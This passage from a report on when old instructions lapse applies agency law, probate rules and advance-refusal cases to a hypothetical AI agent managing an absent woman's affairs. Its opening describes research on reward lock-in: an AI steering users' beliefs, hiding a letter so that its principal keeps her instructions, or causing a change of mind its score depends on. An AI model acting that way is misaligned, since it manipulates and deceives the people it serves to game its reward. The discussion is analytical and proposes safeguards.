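Judging the AI by Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, the AI's best strategy is to keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns at the start what a patient approves of, then encourages unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would later have questioned.

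If the agent's reward depends on how satisfied Ana is when she returns, it gains by gradually persuading her in its letters to like whatever it has done. If its reward depends on following her original instructions, it gains by keeping her from reconsidering them, perhaps by not forwarding a letter from the hospice that looked after her mother. Even a reward for accurate confidence can be exploited, since an agent that has predicted a change of mind can improve its score by causing it.

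Carroll and colleagues find that making the AI plan over a shorter period helps only in part, because it can remove some incentives to influence people but create others. They also point out that we can't distinguish good influence from bad by the mathematics alone, because the same numbers could describe influence that Bob would welcome if the story about him were different.

They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which past or future self to serve. Ana's agent can at least avoid the obvious temptations by using neutral wording that she approved before leaving, forwarding news whether or not it favours the current instructions, and leaving the scoring of its work to someone who doesn't benefit from her answers. These precautions matter most after a bereavement, when she may be easier to influence and the agent has the most reason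 to write to her.

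## Legal and clinical rules triggered by events

Legislators, judges and doctors have long had to deal with outdated instructions. Each of their rules treats certain events as reasons to stop trusting what someone wanted earlier, though none contains hazard ratios. Some rules are open standards, which leave a person to judge whether an event has undermined an instruction. Others are fixed triggers, under which a particular event, such as a divorce, automatically cancels a particular instruction.

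### When circumstances end an agent's authority

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. It defines an agent as a person, so it doesn't directly cover AI systems, but it addresses the same problem. Under section 3.09(2), reprinted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority can end without any message from the principal. It ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to the action.

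Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of an agent who is told to buy silver, which then doubles in price overnight. The principal probably wanted silver because it seemed worth buying at the old price, so the order was a derived wish that has lost its basis. But a jeweller who needs the metal for a customer might still want it. The textbook allows for this by saying that the price change may terminate or suspend the agent's authority, and a suspension gives the agent time to ask the principal.

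According to the textbook, the outbreak of war also ends an agent's authority if a principal who had heard about it would presumably want the agent to stop. The bankruptcy of either the principal or the agent ends that authority without any need to infer what the principal would want.

Section 3.09(2) works like an action limit on distrust, but it doesn't specify a number. If "reasonably conclude" means "think more likely than not", the limit is 0.5 for every instruction. At month 24, Ana's agent would then still have authority to pay the charity, where distrust is 0.369, but not to keep up the flat, where it is 0.532. The earlier calculations, which accounted for how much each mistake would harm her, instead supported stopping the gift and keeping the flat. Losing authority over the flat wouldn't entitle the agent to sell it, and might prevent the agent from renewing its insurance. A court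 could consider the stakes when deciding what was reasonable, but the section doesn't require it to.

Under this standard, the agent also has to guess how large a change must be to end the order. A 5 percent rise in the price of silver surely doesn't, but a 40 percent rise might. The principal can avoid the problem by stating a maximum price.

### Fixed rules for divorce and marriage

Under Section 2-804 of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for American states, divorce automatically cancels any revocable gift that one spouse made to the other in a will, a life insurance policy or a similar document, unless the document or a court order provides otherwise.

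The US Supreme Court considered Minnesota's version in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause* reprints much of the majority opinion. Mark Sveen married Kaye Melin in 1997, bought life insurance the next year and named her the main beneficiary, with his two children next in line. Minnesota passed its law in 2002. The couple divorced in 2007, and Sveen died in 2011 without changing the policy. Melin argued that the state could not apply the law to a policy bought before the law was passed.

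The Court ruled against Melin by eight votes to one. It reasoned that most divorced people don't want to enrich a former spouse, so the law usually does what the policyholder would want. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, the Court also thought Sveen could not reasonably have expected his choice of beneficiary to survive a divorce. If he still wanted Melin to have the money, he only had to send the insurer a form.

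Suppose 80 percent of divorced policyholders no longer want their former spouse to benefit, and 30 percent fill in a new form after the divorce, regardless of what they want. If the old choice stands by default, the money goes to the wrong person in 56 percent of cases (0.7 × 80), compared with 14 percent (0.7 × 20) if divorce cancels it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, cancelling is the better default whenever more than half of divorced policyholders want it.

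The law also changes what silence means. Sveen did nothing for four years after the divorce. If he knew about the law, his silence suggests that he was content for his children to get the money. If he didn't, he may have wanted Melin to have it, or he may have forgotten about the policy.

Federal law can override a rule like Minnesota's. Cahn (2018) notes in *Sveen v. Melin* that the Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down such state rules where they conflict with federal statutes on insurance and retirement benefits. An agent that knew only about the divorce could therefore be wrong about who would receive a particular benefit.

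Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, another American model law, a spouse who holds a power of attorney loses it even sooner, when either spouse files for divorce, unless the document says otherwise. If Ben had appointed his wife as his agent, her authority would have ended when he filed in month 10, but she would have remained the beneficiary of his life insurance until the divorce was final. The difference makes sense because a hostile agent can quickly empty a bank account, while a beneficiary gets nothing until the policyholder dies. But if Ben died before the divorce was final, the insurance money would go to his wife, even though he had probably stopped wanting that months earlier.

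In England and Wales, marriage revokes a person's whole will, unless they made it expecting to marry that person and intended it to survive the marriage. If Ana had an English will leaving money to her local charity and married while she was away, the marriage would cancel the gift. If she then died without children or a new will, her husband would inherit everything. In the model's terms, the rule sets the probability that marriage changes each wish in the will to 1, even for wishes that have nothing to do with a spouse.

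The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in May 2025 that Parliament abolish the rule that marriage revokes a will. One of its concerns was predatory marriage, in which someone marries a vulnerable person to inherit from them. The recommendation has no legal force by itself, so the rule remains in force until Parliament passes an Act to change it.

### A refusal of blood and a change of faith

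English courts used an open standard in *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003). A young woman known as AE needed a blood transfusion to save her life and could no longer decide for herself. Two years earlier, as a Jehovah's Witness, she had signed a detailed document refusing blood in any circumstances. A valid refusal of this kind binds doctors even if the patient will die. Her father asked the court to allow the transfusion. Since signing, AE had become engaged to a Muslim and planned to convert to Islam, but she had never withdrawn the refusal.

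The judge, Mr Justice Munby, allowed the transfusion. 39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions* (2012) explains that he held that people can always revoke an advance refusal, in writing or by word of mouth, even if it says that they can't. AE's refusal assumed that she was a Jehovah's Witness, so in this report's terms it was a derived wish. Munby found that she had revoked it by rejecting that faith. Even if he was wrong about this, he said, there was considerable doubt about whether the refusal still held, and the court had to resolve that doubt in favour of preserving her life.

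Anyone who claimed that an undisputed refusal no longer held first had to point to some reason for thinking so, such as the patient's words, her conduct or a loss of faith. Those who relied on the refusal then had to prove that it was still valid. Because her life was at stake, their evidence had to be "clear and convincing".

In effect, this sets a very low action limit for following the refusal. If a court considers an unwanted death nine times as bad as an unwanted transfusion, it should follow the refusal only while distrust is below 0.1. Suppose distrust was 0.05 before the news of the engagement. By Bayes' rule, the news would raise distrust past the limit if the news was more than about 2.1 times as likely when the patient had changed her mind as when she hadn't.

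Heywood (2014), in *Revisiting Advance Decision Making Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, argues that this made refusals too easy to defeat. AE's refusal was recent, detailed, signed and witnessed, and he asks what more she could have done. He suggests that anyone who challenges a written refusal should have to prove that it probably no longer holds. That would raise the limit to 0.5. With the same starting distrust, the news would then have to be 19 times as likely after a change of mind as without one.

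Heywood's proposal would better protect patients from relatives who merely dislike their choice. But AE's witnessed signature is evidence of what she wanted when she signed, and gives little evidence of whether she still wanted it after she left her faith. A planned conversion may well be strong enough evidence to meet even Heywood's higher threshold.

The deeper problem is that the court decided how bad each outcome would be. A devout Jehovah's Witness may consider a transfusion worse than death, in which case the factor of nine is wrong for her. Munby's rule protects patients who have changed their minds, but it puts some who haven't at risk of being treated against their wishes.

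### Unforeseen circumstances and inconsistent behaviour

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 now governs advance refusals in England and Wales. Under section 25(4)(c), a refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that

- circumstances exist that the person did not anticipate when they made it, and
- those circumstances would have affected the decision if the person had anticipated them.

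A new drug that cures a once-fatal disease might meet both conditions. A religious conversion might too, if the person had never imagined leaving their faith.

This test concerns what the person would have decided in the past, but Ana's agent needs to know what she wants now, which can be different. If Ana's mother was already gravely ill when Ana left, Ana presumably took her likely death into account, so the test would give the agent no reason to doubt the charity gift. That is sensible if Ana thought it through, but people can foresee an event and still misjudge what they will want after it, as in L. A. Paul's example of parenthood.

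Section 25(2)(c) covers behaviour instead of circumstances. It makes a refusal invalid if the person has done something "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their "fixed decision". In *Re PW (Jehovah's Witness)*, Poole (2021) applied this to Mrs W, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease and a bleeding stomach tumour. She had signed a refusal of blood in 2001 and attended Jehovah's Witness meetings until very recently. Her doctors thought she might live another five to ten years with a transfusion and treatment.

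No single event had undermined her refusal, so the judge relied on a series of smaller signs:

- In 2020, Mrs W gave her four children authority over her medical care. She surely knew that they were hostile to her faith, but she did not mention blood to them.
- In 2021, she had a "do not resuscitate" notice removed from her records, again without mentioning blood.
- In hospital, she told a doctor that she would accept disease-free blood if it would save her life. Half an hour later, she refused it.

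The judge required the hospital to show that Mrs W's refusal was probably invalid. This burden of proof was closer to Heywood's proposal than to Munby's rule, but the hospital met it.

The evidence from 2020 could support the opposite conclusion. When Mrs W gave her children authority over her care, she specifically withheld decisions about life-sustaining treatment, as someone relying on an earlier refusal of blood might do. The judge acknowledged that the evidence was mixed. Treating each act as a separate sign could also overstate the evidence, because forgetting the document could explain both of the first two.

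### Advice to review a directive

Doctors and lawyers also advise people to keep their directives up to date. A common American rule, which appears in the American Bar Association's guidance, is to review a directive at each of five times:

- **Decade:** the start of each new decade of life.
- **Death:** the death of someone close.
- **Divorce:** a divorce or other major change in the family.
- **Diagnosis:** the diagnosis of a serious illness.
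- **Decline:** a marked decline in health, especially one that makes it harder to live independently.

The first is a fixed interval and the others are events, so the advice resembles a low baseline hazard that rises after certain events. Almost half of the older Americans with a charity in their estate plans no longer included one ten years later, so a decade is a long time to rely on the interval alone.

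These events prompt a review but, unlike a divorce under the Uniform Probate Code, don't cancel anything. If the person still agrees with the directive, a needless review takes them perhaps an hour, so the list can include events that usually leave people's wishes unchanged. A review also gives later readers a more recent date from which to look for reasons to doubt the directive. The official code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act says that a refusal is more likely to be valid if its writer reviews it regularly, and the judge took into account that Mrs W had not reviewed hers in twenty years.

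The advice is useful only while the person who wrote the directive can follow it. A dementia diagnosis, for example, is an urgent reason to review a directive, because the person may soon lose the ability to change it. The agent could use the same list to decide when to write to an absent principal like Ana, but the list would not include her new post.

Making a directive expire unless its writer renews it is riskier. France used to limit directives to three years. 39 Essex Chambers describes an English case in which a similar limit nearly invalidated a patient's directive. XB had motor neurone disease and could communicate only by moving his eyes. He had refused further life-sustaining treatment on a form downloaded from the internet, with a box marked "valid until". By the time a dispute about the form reached court, he could no longer communicate, and the date in the box was only days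 away. The judge upheld the refusal, but only because she found that a professional had filled in the date without asking him.

### Open standards and fixed triggers compared

A fixed trigger produces false alarms when someone's wishes are unusual, such as when a man still wants his former wife to have his life insurance. The Supreme Court considered this acceptable because the policyholder could reverse the result by submitting a form. That argument is much weaker for Ana, who can communicate only slowly and with difficulty, and it fails completely for a patient like AE. An agent should rely less on automatic cancellation the harder it is for the principal to correct a mistake.

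Fixed triggers also miss any change that isn't on the list. If a couple separate but never divorce, Minnesota's rule leaves each as the other's beneficiary, even after twenty years apart. An open standard could take the separation into account, as well as a loss of faith or a doubling in price. But it can produce false alarms, because the person who applies it may mistake ordinary forgetfulness for a change of mind.

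The main advantage of a fixed trigger is its low cost, since an insurer needs only a divorce certificate to apply it. Of every 1,000 divorced policyholders in the example, 700 never fill in a new form, and the automatic rule is wrong for 140 of them. Suppose a judge instead heard all 700 cases at $20,000 each and was right 90 percent of the time. The judge would be wrong in 70 cases, so the hearings would cost $14 million to prevent 70 mistakes, or $200,000 per mistake. That expense would make sense for a very large policy or a decision about whether someone lives, but not for most life insurance.

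Open-ended standards also take time to apply. The judge heard Mrs W's case by telephone between 11.45 pm and 3.25 am because Mrs W could have bled to death at any moment. In another case, published by the National Archives, a judge expressed regret that the court was only then able to rule on the advance refusal of a man with a brain injury. The court would have to wait longer to decide whether the document was genuine.

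Each kind of rule can be abused in a different way. A fixed trigger leaves an agent little room to invent a change of mind, but it rewards anyone who can bring about the event, as in a predatory marriage. Under an open standard, a biased agent or relative can exaggerate what an event implies. AE's father and Mrs W's children wanted the transfusions, and they supplied much of the evidence that the patients had changed. They may have been right, but a court should give more weight to facts it can check independently, such as whether the patient still attended religious meetings.

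### When the agent has not heard

An agent can't respond to an event it doesn't know about, so these rules also have to specify who bears any loss that occurs before the agent finds out.

| Rule | Effect if nobody has told the person acting |
|---|---|
| Restatement, section 3.09(2) | The agent's authority continues |
| Uniform Probate Code, section 2-804 | Divorce still cancels the gift, but an insurer that pays the former spouse in good faith is protected |
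| Uniform Power of Attorney Act | The spouse's authority ends, but anyone who acts under it in good faith without knowing is protected |
| English rule on marriage and wills | Marriage still revokes the will |
| Mental Capacity Act, section 25(4)(c) | The refusal doesn't apply, but a doctor who reasonably believes that it does is not liable for following it |
| Advice to review a directive | Nothing changes, because the advice is for the writer |

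Under the Restatement, the agent can draw conclusions only from circumstances it has some way of knowing about. Similarly, the principal's death or withdrawal of authority takes effect for the agent only once the agent has notice of it. But notice includes facts the agent has reason to know, so Ana's agent probably couldn't excuse the care payments by saying it had left the death notice unopened. An AI system that stored the death notice but failed to connect it with the payments would have an even weaker excuse.

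Section 3.11 separately protects third parties by allowing them to rely on an agent's apparent authority for as long as that is reasonable. If the agent hires a builder to repair Ana's flat when it should have realised that she no longer wanted the work, the builder can still expect her to pay.

AE's doctors would have had to follow her refusal if her father had not come forward. Under the Mental Capacity Act, doctors may give life-sustaining treatment while a court decides whether a refusal is valid, but they must first have some reason to go to court. An open standard therefore depends heavily on relatives and friends who know about the event and are willing to report it.

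The American rule on divorce separates what the principal wanted from whether anyone was at fault. The gift ends on the day of the divorce. An insurer that hasn't heard about the divorce can pay the former spouse without penalty, but the former spouse must then give the money to whoever is entitled to it. Ana's agent could apply the same distinction if it learned in month 16 that her mother had died in month 10. It would have done nothing wrong by paying the bills in between, but it should ask the care home for a refund.
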